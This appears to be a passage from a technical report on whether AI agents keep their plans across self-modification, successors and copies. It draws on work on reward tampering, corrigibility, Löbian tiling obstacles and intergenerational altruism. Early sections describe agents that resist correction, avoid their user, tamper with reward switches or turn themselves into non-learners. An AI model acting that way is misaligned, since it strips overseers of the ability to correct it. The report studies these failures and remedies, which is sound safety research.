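The **realistic** agent predicts that its successor would play carelessly, so it refuses to use the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy such an agent adopts will choose actions that are optimal by the agent's original utility function, however the agent settles ties. The proof has the same structure as the consistency proof. Every possible observation has a positive probability, so if a new policy acted badly after even one of them, adopting it would lower the value of the current choice, and the agent would do better to keep its original policy. As before, the new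 policy might contain bad instructions for situations it will never reach.

The theorem assumes that the utility function doesn't depend on the modifications themselves. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that wants to solve the last problem *itself* and doesn't regard a modified version as itself.

A realistic agent will also resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, because the corrected successor would do worse by the agent's current utility function. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more about their wishes, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

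### Reward functions that change

The problem is more concrete in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them for certain outcomes. The *reward function* that scores the outcomes is usually a computer program. Users may want to update it, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for each rock or each diamond between −1 and +1.

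An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function and so has no incentive to alter that function for a higher score. But its current function may still change from one step to the next. The agent could push two rocks into the goal area when they are worth +2, then meet the user, find that they are worth −2, and start taking them out again.

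An agent that *considers* this inconsistency when it plans predicts that a corrected version of itself would remove the rocks, so it avoids the user and the two switches and gathers rocks. An agent that *ignores* the inconsistency plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It sees nothing to gain or lose from a correction, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

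These agents resemble the sophisticated and naive choosers. The sophisticated agent protects its plan by preventing the later disagreement, so it carries out a plan that its user never wanted. The naive agent abandons its plan to gather rocks, which makes it dynamically inconsistent, but it does what its user intended. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

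Their predictions depend on assumptions that can be false. If other agents can see the reward function, for example, an agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that considers the inconsistency might also change the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

An agent can accept correction and still be consistent if its utility function refers to the reward function that its user *intended*. It doesn't know that function, so it treats the user's correction as evidence, just as Agent 2 treated the test result when it chose between methods A and B. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning*. In the example, if the agent knows that it can trust the user, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The correction changes the agent's probabilities but not its utility function, so the consistency proof applies.

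The designer must specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If that specification is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative and ignore it. The agent may also have too strong an incentive to seek information. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes the goal. It gives a procedure for making a goal *corrigible*, meaning that an agent with the new goal accepts updates to it. The procedure works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, and under a further condition the agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal. This directly answers Omohundro's argument, since an agent can have a reason to preserve its goal even if it doesn't value the goal's survival for its own sake.

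### Shared goals without trust

Agent 1 may refuse to hand over to a successor with exactly the same goals, because it can't be sure that the successor works properly. Suppose passing on the block is worth 9 if Agent 2 reasons correctly and nothing if it has a hidden fault, while using the block at once is still worth 4. Agent 1 then passes it on only if it thinks the chance that Agent 2 reasons correctly is above 4/9. If it puts the chance at 40%, it uses the block, even if Agent 2 would have carried out the plan.

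This is a failure of trust, because Agent 1 would change its mind if it learned exactly what Agent 2 would do at every choice point. If the failure were one of preference, Agent 1 would still object after learning this. For example, when Agent 1 has the weights 1, ½, ½ and Agent 2 applies them from its own period, Agent 1 can predict Agent 2's choices perfectly and objects because it knows what they will be.

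The best-known failure of trust arises for agents that act only on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design *tiles* if an agent built that way would approve of successors built the same way. According to LessWrong's entry *Tiling Agents*, trust here means being able to prove that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

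Suppose Agent 1 takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build an Agent 2 that follows the same rule in the same system. A more capable successor is useful because it finds actions that its builder would not have found, so Agent 1 cannot list Agent 2's actions in advance and check each one. Agent 1 therefore needs a general guarantee that any action Agent 2 proves safe in T really is safe.

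*Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. According to the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. Let S be the statement that some disastrous action is safe. If T could prove the general guarantee, it could prove the guarantee for S, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove S. Agent 1 would have a proof that the disastrous action is safe, even though the guarantee was meant to exclude false proofs.

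A sound system therefore can't prove the guarantee, even though it is true. Agent 1 cannot certify a successor with the same goals and exactly the same way of reasoning. It could certify a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could only certify one with an even weaker system, and so on.

The obstacle depends on the agent requiring proof. An agent that maximises expected utility could hand over to its successor if it were 99% confident in it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes replacing complete certification with approximate trust over a limited period. It concludes that the formal obstacles limit repeated self-improvement but don't rule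 it out.

### Attempts to prove trust without certainty

Demski and colleagues try to supply the missing result. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent if it could. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it had any evidence. In the coin puzzle, such an agent pays the $10.

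Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan in one calculation. If its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself, because some plan without modifications produces the same behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the one calculation settles every choice in advance, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

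Trust is harder to prove for an agent that makes each choice separately. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that presses a red or green button, has its memory of the press erased, and then presses again. It knows it will earn $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below ⅓. It may therefore press red twice and earn only $5, even though it has the same goal both times.

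This doesn't contradict the consistency proof. The best plan is still to press green twice, and an agent that expected the other press to be green would press green too. But agents can share a utility function without having that expectation. If they can't see each other's choices, they can still settle on the worse plan, because neither would gain by departing from it alone.

To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues add assumptions about how well the agent's separate choices fit together, and prove that the agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. This meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition that a useful result must not require the first agent to be able to predict what its successor will do.

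But the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Before the agent knows what it will choose later, it must also either judge the value of that choice correctly or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches and leave open how to extend them to agents with limited computing power.

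A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make errors in estimating that value. An error of a given size can make self-modification look better than it is by at most the same amount. The proof doesn't remove this error, so the agent will come to trust itself fully only if its estimates improve as it learns.

Agent 1 could also test a proposed successor. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that must accept or reject each proposed update to an agent. The standard of true performance stays fixed, so there is no disagreement about goals. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A proposed program can run the gate on itself, then succeed if the gate rejects it and fail if the gate accepts it, so either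 decision is wrong.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that use randomness and are right at least two-thirds of the time. It also holds for a procedure that only has to find one improvement among the proposals if one exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about gates is close to a classical result in computability theory.

The theorem rules out only a perfect gate. A gate can still avoid every bad update by rejecting some good ones, and Agent 1 has no reason to propose a program designed to defeat its own test. The gate can also limit how long it runs each program and how many proposals it considers. It can then make perfect decisions, but only as judged by what it can measure within those limits.

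That standard can diverge from the true one over a series of successors. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true score. Suppose each new agent solves one more of the test problems and two fewer of the others. After ten updates, the test score is 10 higher, but the latest agent solves 10 fewer problems overall than the first, even if every agent wanted to solve as many as possible.

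## Agents that care about how well every descendant fares

The agents in the consistency proof valued the same outcomes, so it made no difference which of them was deciding. Suppose instead that agents care how well their successors fare. A successor's total welfare depends on what that successor cares about, which may include the welfare of later agents. If every agent in a chain cares about all its descendants in this way, the later agents will sometimes want to depart from the first agent's plan, even though this kind of concern might be expected to bring a builder and its descendants closer together.

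Call the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each agent's number is its distance from the first.

### Direct and indirect altruism

The central result comes from *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017), which models a line of generations, each of which consumes something and cares about those that follow. Galperti and Strulovici point out that the model also fits a single person who cares about his future selves. It fits a chain of artificial agents equally well.

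Altruism is *pure* if it concerns another agent's total welfare, *U*, and *paternalistic* if it concerns only that agent's period payoff, *u*. A mother whose only wish for her son is that he eat well is paternalistic. If she also cares about the pleasure he takes in his own daughter's meals, her altruism is pure.

Pure altruism is *direct* if the agent counts the total welfare of every descendant in its own right. It is *indirect* if the agent counts only the total welfare of its immediate successor. With a weight of 0.4 per step, the two formulas are:

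- **Indirect:** U₀ = u₀ + 0.4U₁
- **Direct:** U₀ = u₀ + 0.4U₁ + 0.16U₂ + 0.064U₃ + …

An indirectly altruistic agent still gives some weight to its remote descendants, because U₁ includes Agent 1's concern for Agent 2, whose welfare includes concern for Agent 3. The economist Tjalling Koopmans published the general model of this kind in 1960, and Robert Barro used a version of it in 1974 to study government debt. According to *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013), the model implies that your grandparents care about you only because your happiness makes your parents happy.

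To apply either formula, Agent 0 needs a way to work out how well its descendants will fare by their own standards. Galperti and Strulovici assume it *projects* its own formula onto them. It may do so because it doesn't know what agents far in the future will want, or because it thinks its own principles are sound and expects later agents to adopt them.

*Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency* (Billot and Qu, 2022) uses "altruism" in a different sense. Its "perfect altruism" is a unanimity condition on how a society combines the preferences of individuals with different discount factors, so its conclusion only sounds like the opposite of this section's.

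### The theorem

The result has three premises:

1. **Pure altruism.** Each agent's ranking depends only on its own payoff and on the total welfare of later agents.
2. **Concern beyond the next agent.** Each agent counts the welfare of its immediate successor and of at least one later agent.
3. **The same formula.** Every agent applies the same formula from its own position, which is the property that Halevy calls time invariance.

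Galperti and Strulovici prove that such agents can't be dynamically consistent. They also prove that a chain satisfying the first and third premises is consistent if each agent cares only about its own payoff and its immediate successor's welfare, and always prefers that welfare to be higher. They use the stronger kind of consistency, so the first result guarantees a disagreement in at least one decision tree, but not in every one.

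For the proof, suppose that Agent 1 is indifferent between saving some of its resources and using them all. It would be better off now if it used them all, but it cares about the later agents who would benefit from saving, and the two considerations balance. In a consistent chain, Agent 0 would have to be indifferent too. But Agent 0 also cares about the later agents directly, and they fare better if Agent 1 saves, so Agent 0 strictly prefers saving. The only way to avoid this conflict is for Agent 0 to give the later agents no weight beyond what they already have in Agent 1's welfare.

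This argument doesn't depend on impatience, on how the agents combine welfare, or on the chain being endless. Agents in a finite chain can't all have exactly the same formula, because the last ones have fewer descendants to count, but Galperti and Strulovici note that the same disagreement arises with only three periods. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2023), in *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency*, describe it as well known that dynastic models with general altruistic preferences lead to inconsistency.

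### Counting the grandchild twice

Galperti and Strulovici use the example of a grandmother, her son and his daughter to explain the disagreement. The grandmother has two reasons to want her granddaughter to do well: it makes her son better off, and she cares about the girl herself. The son counts his daughter's welfare only once, so the grandmother thinks he should leave his daughter more than he wants to.

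A formula from Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, shows how much difference the double counting makes. It converts weights on total welfare into weights on period payoffs. Let *w*(*s*) be the weight an agent gives to the welfare of the agent *s* steps ahead, and *p*(*t*) the weight it ends up giving to the payoff of the agent *t* steps ahead. Its own payoff has a weight of 1, so *p*(0) = 1. Then:

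*p*(*t*) = *w*(1)*p*(*t* − 1) + *w*(2)*p*(*t* − 2) + … + *w*(*t*)*p*(0)

Each term covers one agent whose welfare depends on the payoff. Agent 3's payoff, for example, matters to Agent 0 because it affects the welfare of Agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 0 gives Agent 1's welfare a weight of *w*(1), and Agent 1 gives Agent 3's payoff a weight of *p*(2), because Agent 3 is two steps ahead of it. If the weight on welfare *t* steps ahead is 0.4 to the power *t*, the payoff weights are:

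- *p*(1) = 0.4
- *p*(2) = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.32
- *p*(3) = 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.064 = 0.256

Galperti and Strulovici reach the same weights by counting routes. Agent 0 can care about Agent 3's payoff directly, through Agent 1, through Agent 2, or through both. Each of these four routes has a weight of 0.064, for a total of 0.256. Each step after the first doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each route by 0.4, so from Agent 2 onward, each payoff weight is 0.8 times the previous one.

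Now suppose Agent 1 can give up 1 unit of its own payoff so that Agent 2 gains 2. The table shows how each agent scores this transfer.

| Kind of altruism | Payoff weights | Agent 0's score | Agent 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1, 0.4, 0.32 | −0.4 + 2 × 0.32 = +0.24 | −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Indirect | 1, 0.4, 0.16 | −0.4 + 2 × 0.16 = −0.08 | −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 |

Under indirect altruism, both agents reject the transfer. Agent 0 cares about the transfer only because it changes Agent 1's welfare, so Agent 0's score is always 0.4 times Agent 1's and has the same sign. Under direct altruism, Agent 0 also adds 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 for Agent 2's gain, which raises its score from −0.08 to +0.24. Agent 0's best plan therefore includes the transfer, but Agent 1 refuses to make it.

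Agent 1 is no more selfish than Agent 0. If Agent 0 could give up 1 unit so that Agent 1 gained 2, it would also score the transfer at −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and refuse. Agent 0 wants its successor to make a sacrifice that it wouldn't make in the same position. Galperti and Strulovici call this *present-generation bias*. They prove that the bias follows whenever an agent's welfare rises with the total welfare of each of its descendants, even if the agent doesn't simply add up their welfare.

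### How far apart the two agents are

Agent 1 is willing to give up 1 unit if Agent 2 gains more than 2.5. With direct altruism, Agent 0 wants Agent 1 to do so if Agent 2 gains more than 1.25. They disagree when Agent 2 would gain between 1.25 and 2.5.

The gap depends on how much weight Agent 0 puts directly on Agent 2's welfare. In the next table, every agent gives its immediate successor's welfare a weight of 0.4, and only the weight on the agent after that varies. Agent 0's total weight on Agent 2's payoff is then 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4, through Agent 1) plus its direct weight on Agent 2's welfare.

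| Direct weight on Agent 2's welfare | Total weight on Agent 2's payoff | Gain Agent 0 requires | Gain Agent 1 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.32 | More than 1.25 | More than 2.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | More than 2 | More than 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.16 | More than 2.5 | More than 2.5 |
| −0.16 | 0 | No gain is enough | More than 2.5 |

A small amount of direct concern for remote descendants therefore causes only a small disagreement. If an agent cares about them almost entirely through its concern for its immediate successor, its successors will seldom break its plan, even though the agent fails the test for dynamic consistency.

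The negative weight in the last row describes a paternalistic agent, which cares only about its immediate successor's payoff. Because Agent 1's welfare includes concern for Agent 2, an agent that counted Agent 1's total welfare would give Agent 2's payoff a weight of 0.16. To reduce this to zero, it would need to put a weight of −0.16 on Agent 2's welfare. Sáez-Martí and Weibull describe such an agent as spiteful towards the agent two steps ahead, though it is unusual only in ignoring what its successor cares about. It regards any sacrifice that Agent 1 makes for Agent 2 as a waste, while Agent 1 would give up 1 unit for Agent 2 to gain 3. This chain is also inconsistent, but here the later agent is more generous than the earlier one.

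The number of remote descendants an agent counts makes little difference. If each agent counted only the next two, with weights of 0.4 and 0.16, its weights on its own payoff and those of the next three agents would be 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.192. The transfer would get the same scores as before, and only the weights on agents three or more steps ahead would be lower.

### From welfare weights to quasi-hyperbolic discounting

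The payoff weights 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256 are quasi-hyperbolic, with β = ½ and δ = 0.8, the same values as in the earlier choice between 10 and 15 units. These preferences could come from a bias towards the present, but an agent that cares about the total welfare of every descendant has exactly the same ones.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull find that β is always ½ when the weights on welfare fall by a constant factor, starting with the agent's own. Galperti and Strulovici allow all the weights on descendants' welfare to be scaled up or down together, so the weight *t* steps ahead is γαᵗ. Then:

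β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α

With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, this gives the familiar β = ½ and δ = 0.8. With γ = 4 and α = 0.1, it gives β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and so the weights 1, 0.4 and 0.2 from the second row of the table above. As γ rises, β approaches 1 but never reaches it. Galperti and Strulovici interpret γ as how vividly an agent imagines its descendants' welfare, so in their model, imagining that welfare more vividly reduces present bias.

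Sáez-Martí and Weibull also use their formula in reverse to show that constant discounting corresponds to a positive weight on the immediate successor's welfare and no direct weight on anyone else's. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced quasi-hyperbolic weights in 1968 as a model of imperfect altruism between generations, and treated constant discounting as perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici argue the opposite, that quasi-hyperbolic weights reflect deeper altruism than constant discounting does.

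Direct altruism determines which agents' welfare counts in its own right, but not how much a builder will sacrifice, so deeper altruism is not necessarily more generous. An agent with the weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64 will give up more for its descendants than one with the weights 1, 0.4 and 0.32, even though the first agent directly counts the welfare of only one descendant.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull also apply the conversion to real people, using an estimate from annual US data that puts β at 0.55 and δ at 0.96. If those numbers reflect concern for future selves, people give a weight of just over a half to their total welfare next year and a little under a quarter to their total welfare the year after. β would be ½ if concern for future welfare fell by a constant factor each year. The estimate is close to that, but Sáez-Martí and Weibull caution against making much of this, partly because the estimate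 probably depends on the length of the periods in the data.

Payoff weights are this simple only if an agent's concern rises in proportion to its descendants' welfare. Galperti and Strulovici show that this requires the agent's tradeoff between its own payoff and its immediate successor's not to depend on what later agents get, and its tradeoff between its own payoff and later agents' not to depend on what its immediate successor gets.

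If extra welfare counts for less when a descendant is already doing well, the weights depend on how well everyone is doing. Suppose α is still 0.4, but each extra unit of a descendant's welfare adds half as much as before. For a small transfer, Agent 1 now requires a gain of 5 per unit and Agent 0 requires 1.67. Both have become less generous, and the ratio between their requirements has risen from 2 to 3. They still disagree in the same direction, because Agent 0 still has the additional reason to favour Agent 2.

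Strong concern for descendants can also make payoff weights grow with distance. If the welfare weights are powers of 0.6, the payoff weights one to four steps ahead are 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and about 1.04, so the agent values a payoff four steps ahead more than its own. In an endless chain these weights have no finite sum, and Galperti and Strulovici's axioms exclude them. In a chain with a known end the sum is finite, but the agents still disagree about how to weigh Agent 1's payoff against Agent 2's. Agent 0 gives Agent 2's payoff 1.2 times the weight of Agent 1's, while Agent 1 gives Agent 2's payoff 0.6 times the weight of its own.

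### Whether AI successors meet the premises

The theorem applies to AI successors only if **each version has a payoff of its own**. Suppose instead that every agent wants the chain as a whole to solve as many problems as possible. Let *W* be the total number solved, and suppose each agent also draws satisfaction from its descendants' satisfaction, with weights of 0.4 and 0.16. In a chain of three:

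- U₂ = *W*
- U₁ = *W* + 0.4U₂ = 1.4*W*
- U₀ = *W* + 0.4U₁ + 0.16U₂ = 1.72*W*

Agent 0 still counts Agent 2 twice, but this causes no conflict because every agent's welfare depends on the same thing, so all three rank every plan by *W*. Double counting does matter if *u* is the number of problems an agent solves itself, the reward it receives while in use, or how well its own period of operation goes for it. Training each version to care about its own score may therefore create the conflict, and a designer avoids it by training every version to care about the project's overall result.

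The conflict also depends on **whether the successor applies the formula from its own position**. Someone who copies a program usually copies its formula word for word, including words such as "my" and "next". Unless the formula refers to agents by name, Agent 1 will then give full weight to its own payoff, which Agent 0 weighted at only 0.4. The builder of a program can check whether a successor has the same formula, while a person can only guess whether descendants, who may not have been born, will share theirs.

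Agent 0 may still disagree with a successor that uses a different formula. Suppose that Agent 1 gives Agent 2's welfare a weight of 0.6, and Agent 0 takes this into account when it assesses Agent 1's welfare. Agent 1 now approves a transfer only if Agent 2 gains more than 1.67 units. But Agent 0's weight on Agent 2's payoff has also risen, to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.4, so it requires a gain of just over 1 unit. As long as Agent 0 correctly judges Agent 1's welfare by Agent 1's own standard, its score for a transfer is 0.4 times Agent 1's score plus 0.16 times Agent 2's gain. Agent 0 will therefore always favour some transfers that Agent 1 narrowly rejects.

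Differences between agents change the pattern of discounting. Millner (2016) shows that the standard derivations of constant and quasi-hyperbolic discounting from pure altruism are not robust when generations differ, as successive AI versions might well do. Indirect altruism is still consistent in that case if each agent knows its successor's formula. For example, if Agent 0 gives Agent 1's welfare a weight of 0.4 and Agent 1 gives Agent 2's welfare a weight of 0.6, Agent 0's weights on the three agents' payoffs are 1, 0.4 and 0.24. Both Agent 0 and Agent 1 then give Agent 2's payoff 0.6 times the weight of Agent 1's.

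Finally, the builder has to **care about agents beyond the next one**. A designer could rule this out by giving every version indirect altruism, but each agent would then rely entirely on its immediate successor's judgement. If Agent 1 gives up 1 unit and Agent 2 gains 2.5, Agent 1 is indifferent, so an indirectly altruistic Agent 0 is indifferent too. A directly altruistic Agent 0 values the transfer at −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4. Galperti and Strulovici find it unrealistic that a generation should judge the long-run effects of its actions only by what the next generation thinks of them. The restriction is particularly awkward when the builder's immediate successor is a stopgap and later versions will do most of the work.

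### Inheriting weights instead of a formula

A directly altruistic builder can keep its plan by copying its weights, rather than its formula, into Agent 1. Agent 1 then weights its own payoff at 0.4 and Agent 2's at 0.32. Like Agent 0, it scores the transfer at −0.4 + 0.64 = +0.24, so it makes the transfer.

Rescaling these weights so that Agent 1's own payoff has a weight of 1 gives 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. By Sáez-Martí and Weibull's conversion, these are the weights of an agent that gives its immediate successor's welfare a weight of 0.8 and no direct weight to anyone else's. A builder that cares directly about all its descendants therefore does best with a successor that acts as if it cared directly about only its own immediate successor, but twice as much as the builder does.

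Because Agent 0 cares about Agent 1's total welfare, changing what Agent 1 wants also changes Agent 0's own weights if Agent 0 measures that welfare by Agent 1's new formula. Agent 1's welfare now includes 0.8 times Agent 2's payoff, so Agent 0's weight on that payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.48. Agent 0 now wants Agent 1 to give up 1 unit of its own payoff for any gain to Agent 2 above 0.83, but Agent 1 requires a gain of more than 1.25.

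Making Agent 1 even more generous doesn't help. If Agent 1 gives Agent 2's payoff a weight of *c*, Agent 0 will want Agent 1 to act as if the weight were *c* + 0.4, whatever *c* is. The remedy works only if Agent 0 judges how well Agent 1 fares by a fixed standard, separate from the goal it gives Agent 1. The self-modifying chess player that Everitt and colleagues describe faces a similar choice between judging its future by its current utility function and judging it by the one it will have later.

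With a fixed standard, a designer outside the chain can also find consistent weights by adding up everyone's welfare. Galperti and Strulovici consider a planner who gives the total welfare of the agent *t* steps from the start a weight of αᵗ, the same α that appears in the agents' formula. When α = 0.4 and γ = 1, the planner's weights on the first three payoffs are:

- **Agent 0's payoff:** 1
- **Agent 1's payoff:** 0.4 from Agent 0's welfare and 0.4 from Agent 1's own, which makes 0.8
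- **Agent 2's payoff:** 0.32 from Agent 0's welfare, 0.4 × 0.4 from Agent 1's and 0.16 from Agent 2's own, which makes 0.64

These weights fall by a constant factor of 0.8, so the planner is dynamically consistent even though none of the agents agrees with its successor. Giving every agent the planner's weights would also make the chain consistent. Unlike inherited weights, which change only the successors' preferences, this would change agent 0's preferences too, because agent 0 would give its own payoff relatively less weight than it does now.

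Adding up the welfare of consistent agents can instead produce an inconsistent planner. Suppose every agent is indirectly altruistic with a weight of 0.4, and the planner gives the agents' total welfare weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The planner's weights on payoffs are then 1, 0.8 and 0.48. At the start, it wants Agent 1 to give up 1 unit only if Agent 2 gains more than 1.67. If it starts again from Agent 1's position with the same formula, it requires a gain of only more than 1.25. A planner's consistency therefore depends on both the agents' preferences and how it adds up their welfare.

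### Concern for predecessors

In the examples so far, agents have cared only about those that come later. Galperti and Strulovici attribute the disagreement partly to this, because Agent 1 decides after Agent 0's period is over and ignores how its choice affects Agent 0's welfare. If Agent 1 cared about Agent 0's welfare, which is higher when Agent 0's plan succeeds, it would have a reason to follow the plan.

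In their 2017 paper, Galperti and Strulovici work out what happens when concern runs in both directions. Suppose that agents weight the welfare of their predecessors just as they weight that of their successors, at 0.4 for one step and 0.16 for two. With three agents:

- U₀ = u₀ + 0.4U₁ + 0.16U₂
- U₁ = u₁ + 0.4U₂ + 0.4U₀
- U₂ = u₂ + 0.4U₁ + 0.16U₀

Each agent's welfare now depends on the others', so we have to solve the equations together. This gives agent 0 a welfare of about 1.39u₀ + 0.77u₁ + 0.53u₂.

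When its descendants also care about it, Agent 0's weight on Agent 1's payoff, relative to its own, rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and its weight on Agent 2's rises from 0.32 to 0.38. Galperti and Strulovici find this counterintuitive, since one might expect the descendants' concern to make Agent 0's own payoff count for relatively more. They explain that later agents' payoffs also gain weight from the concern that Agents 1 and 2 have for each other, while Agent 0's payoff does not. With only two agents, there is no such extra concern, and Agent 0 trades off the two payoffs exactly as it would if its successor didn't care about it.

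When Agent 1 can give up 1 unit so that Agent 2 gains 2, Agent 0 now scores the transfer at about +0.29 and Agent 1 scores it at about −0.08. They still disagree, but about fewer transfers. Agent 1 now favors a transfer of 1 unit only if Agent 2 gains more than 2.1 units, instead of 2.5, because Agent 1 counts Agent 0's satisfaction with the transfer. Agent 0 requires a gain of more than 1.45 units, instead of 1.25, because Agent 2 cares about Agent 1 and so shares some of Agent 1's loss.

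Stronger concern for predecessors narrows the gap further. If the weight on an agent's immediate predecessor is 0.8 and the weight two steps back is 0.64, Agent 0 requires a gain of more than 1.65 and Agent 1 more than 1.7. The two requirements become equal only when the weight on the immediate predecessor reaches about 0.83. At that point, each agent's welfare adds so much to the others' that the equations no longer have a finite solution.

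## Agents with several successors or copies

So far, this report has considered agents with one immediate successor each. A software agent can easily have several, because it can copy itself or start subagents that run at the same time. These agents can help or harm one another, so they may disagree even if they would agree when taking over one after another.

### Regard for oneself after copying

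Suppose Agent 1 makes two exact copies of itself, North and South, and then shuts down. Each copy can gain 3 units for itself by making the other lose 5. Agent 1 regards both copies as its own future and values their payoffs equally, so it ranks outcomes by the copies' total payoff.

| Outcome | North's payoff | South's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only North takes | 3 | −5 | −2 |
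| Only South takes | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| Both take | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Agent 1's best plan is for neither copy to take anything. But if each copy cares only about itself, taking makes it 3 units better off whatever the other does, so both take and each ends up with −2 units.

The copies still use Agent 1's formula, under which an agent values whoever continues it. Before the copying, that meant both North and South, but afterwards only North's later self continues North. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but support different countries because they live in different places.

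Copies that care partly about each other can still break the plan. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of *k*, taking is worth 3 − 5*k* to a copy, so it takes the 3 units whenever *k* is below 0.6. With *k* = 0.8, it would leave the 3 units but take any gain above 4, while Agent 1 would approve only gains above 5. The disagreement disappears for all payoffs only when *k* is 1.

How much AI systems care about their copies also matters in practice. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AI systems so that they have something to lose by rebelling. It distinguishes an *instance*, one running copy of a model, from the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that its instances share. Under *equal caring*, an instance doesn't mind whether it or another instance gets $5. Under *zero caring*, it doesn't mind whether the other instance gets $5 or nothing.

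In Forethought's main example, a suitably risk-averse AI would cooperate for about 10 cents a day. If instances cared about each other as much as about themselves, paying one of them that amount would be enough to get them all to cooperate. If they didn't care about each other at all, each would need its own payment, and 1,000 instances would cost $100 a day. Forethought recommends paying every instance, which works in both cases and in any case between them.

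Agent 1's plan holds if instances care about each other equally and fails if they don't care about each other at all. But even when instances care equally, different versions may still disagree. If each instance cares about whatever shares its weights, an update that changes those weights makes the old and new versions care about different sets of instances.

If Agent 1 can edit its formula before it makes the copies, it can solve the problem by replacing "whoever continues me" with "North and South", which raises the total from −4 to 0. After the copying, neither copy can solve the problem alone. If North changed its formula, it would give up 3 units and South would still take. Armstrong suggests in a note that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. The example supports this claim for an agent that hasn't yet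 made its copies, but not for one of the copies.

Under Armstrong's principle of consistency over time, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. The principle therefore doesn't cover selfish copies such as North, which remembers Agent 1's plan but has different preferences.

### Copies that decide alike

The copies might follow the plan without any change in what they want. If North and South run the same program on the same inputs, they will make the same choice. Each copy gets −2 if both take and 0 if both refuse, so even a selfish copy that reasons this way will refuse.

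Decision theorists disagree about whether it should. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and North's choice doesn't cause South's. Under *evidential decision theory*, it also considers what its choice indicates. In Conitzer's example, two identically programmed self-driving cars meet. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Conitzer has argued against evidential decision theory, but he thinks there may be something right about its advice to drive defensively here, since the other car is sure to do the same.

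Armstrong calls a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach a *linking*. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads the agents to make it true. "We will choose the same" is self-confirming for North and South, but "We will choose differently" is not, because two identical agents that believed it would still choose the same. Under his anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the best option the linking allows.

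Whether the copies then pass the test of dynamic consistency depends on which continuations are open to them. If North can only choose what South chooses, refusing is its best option, so North agrees with the plan. If taking while South refuses also counts as an option, North ranks it higher, at 3 units, and the plan fails the test even if North refuses.

The linking also weakens as the copies' experiences diverge. Suppose North thinks South will make the same choice with probability *q*, and the opposite choice otherwise. By evidential reasoning, taking is worth −2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) and refusing is worth −5(1 − *q*), so North refuses only if *q* is above 0.8. Copies that care about each other as much as themselves don't need this reasoning to refuse, because taking always lowers their total by 2.

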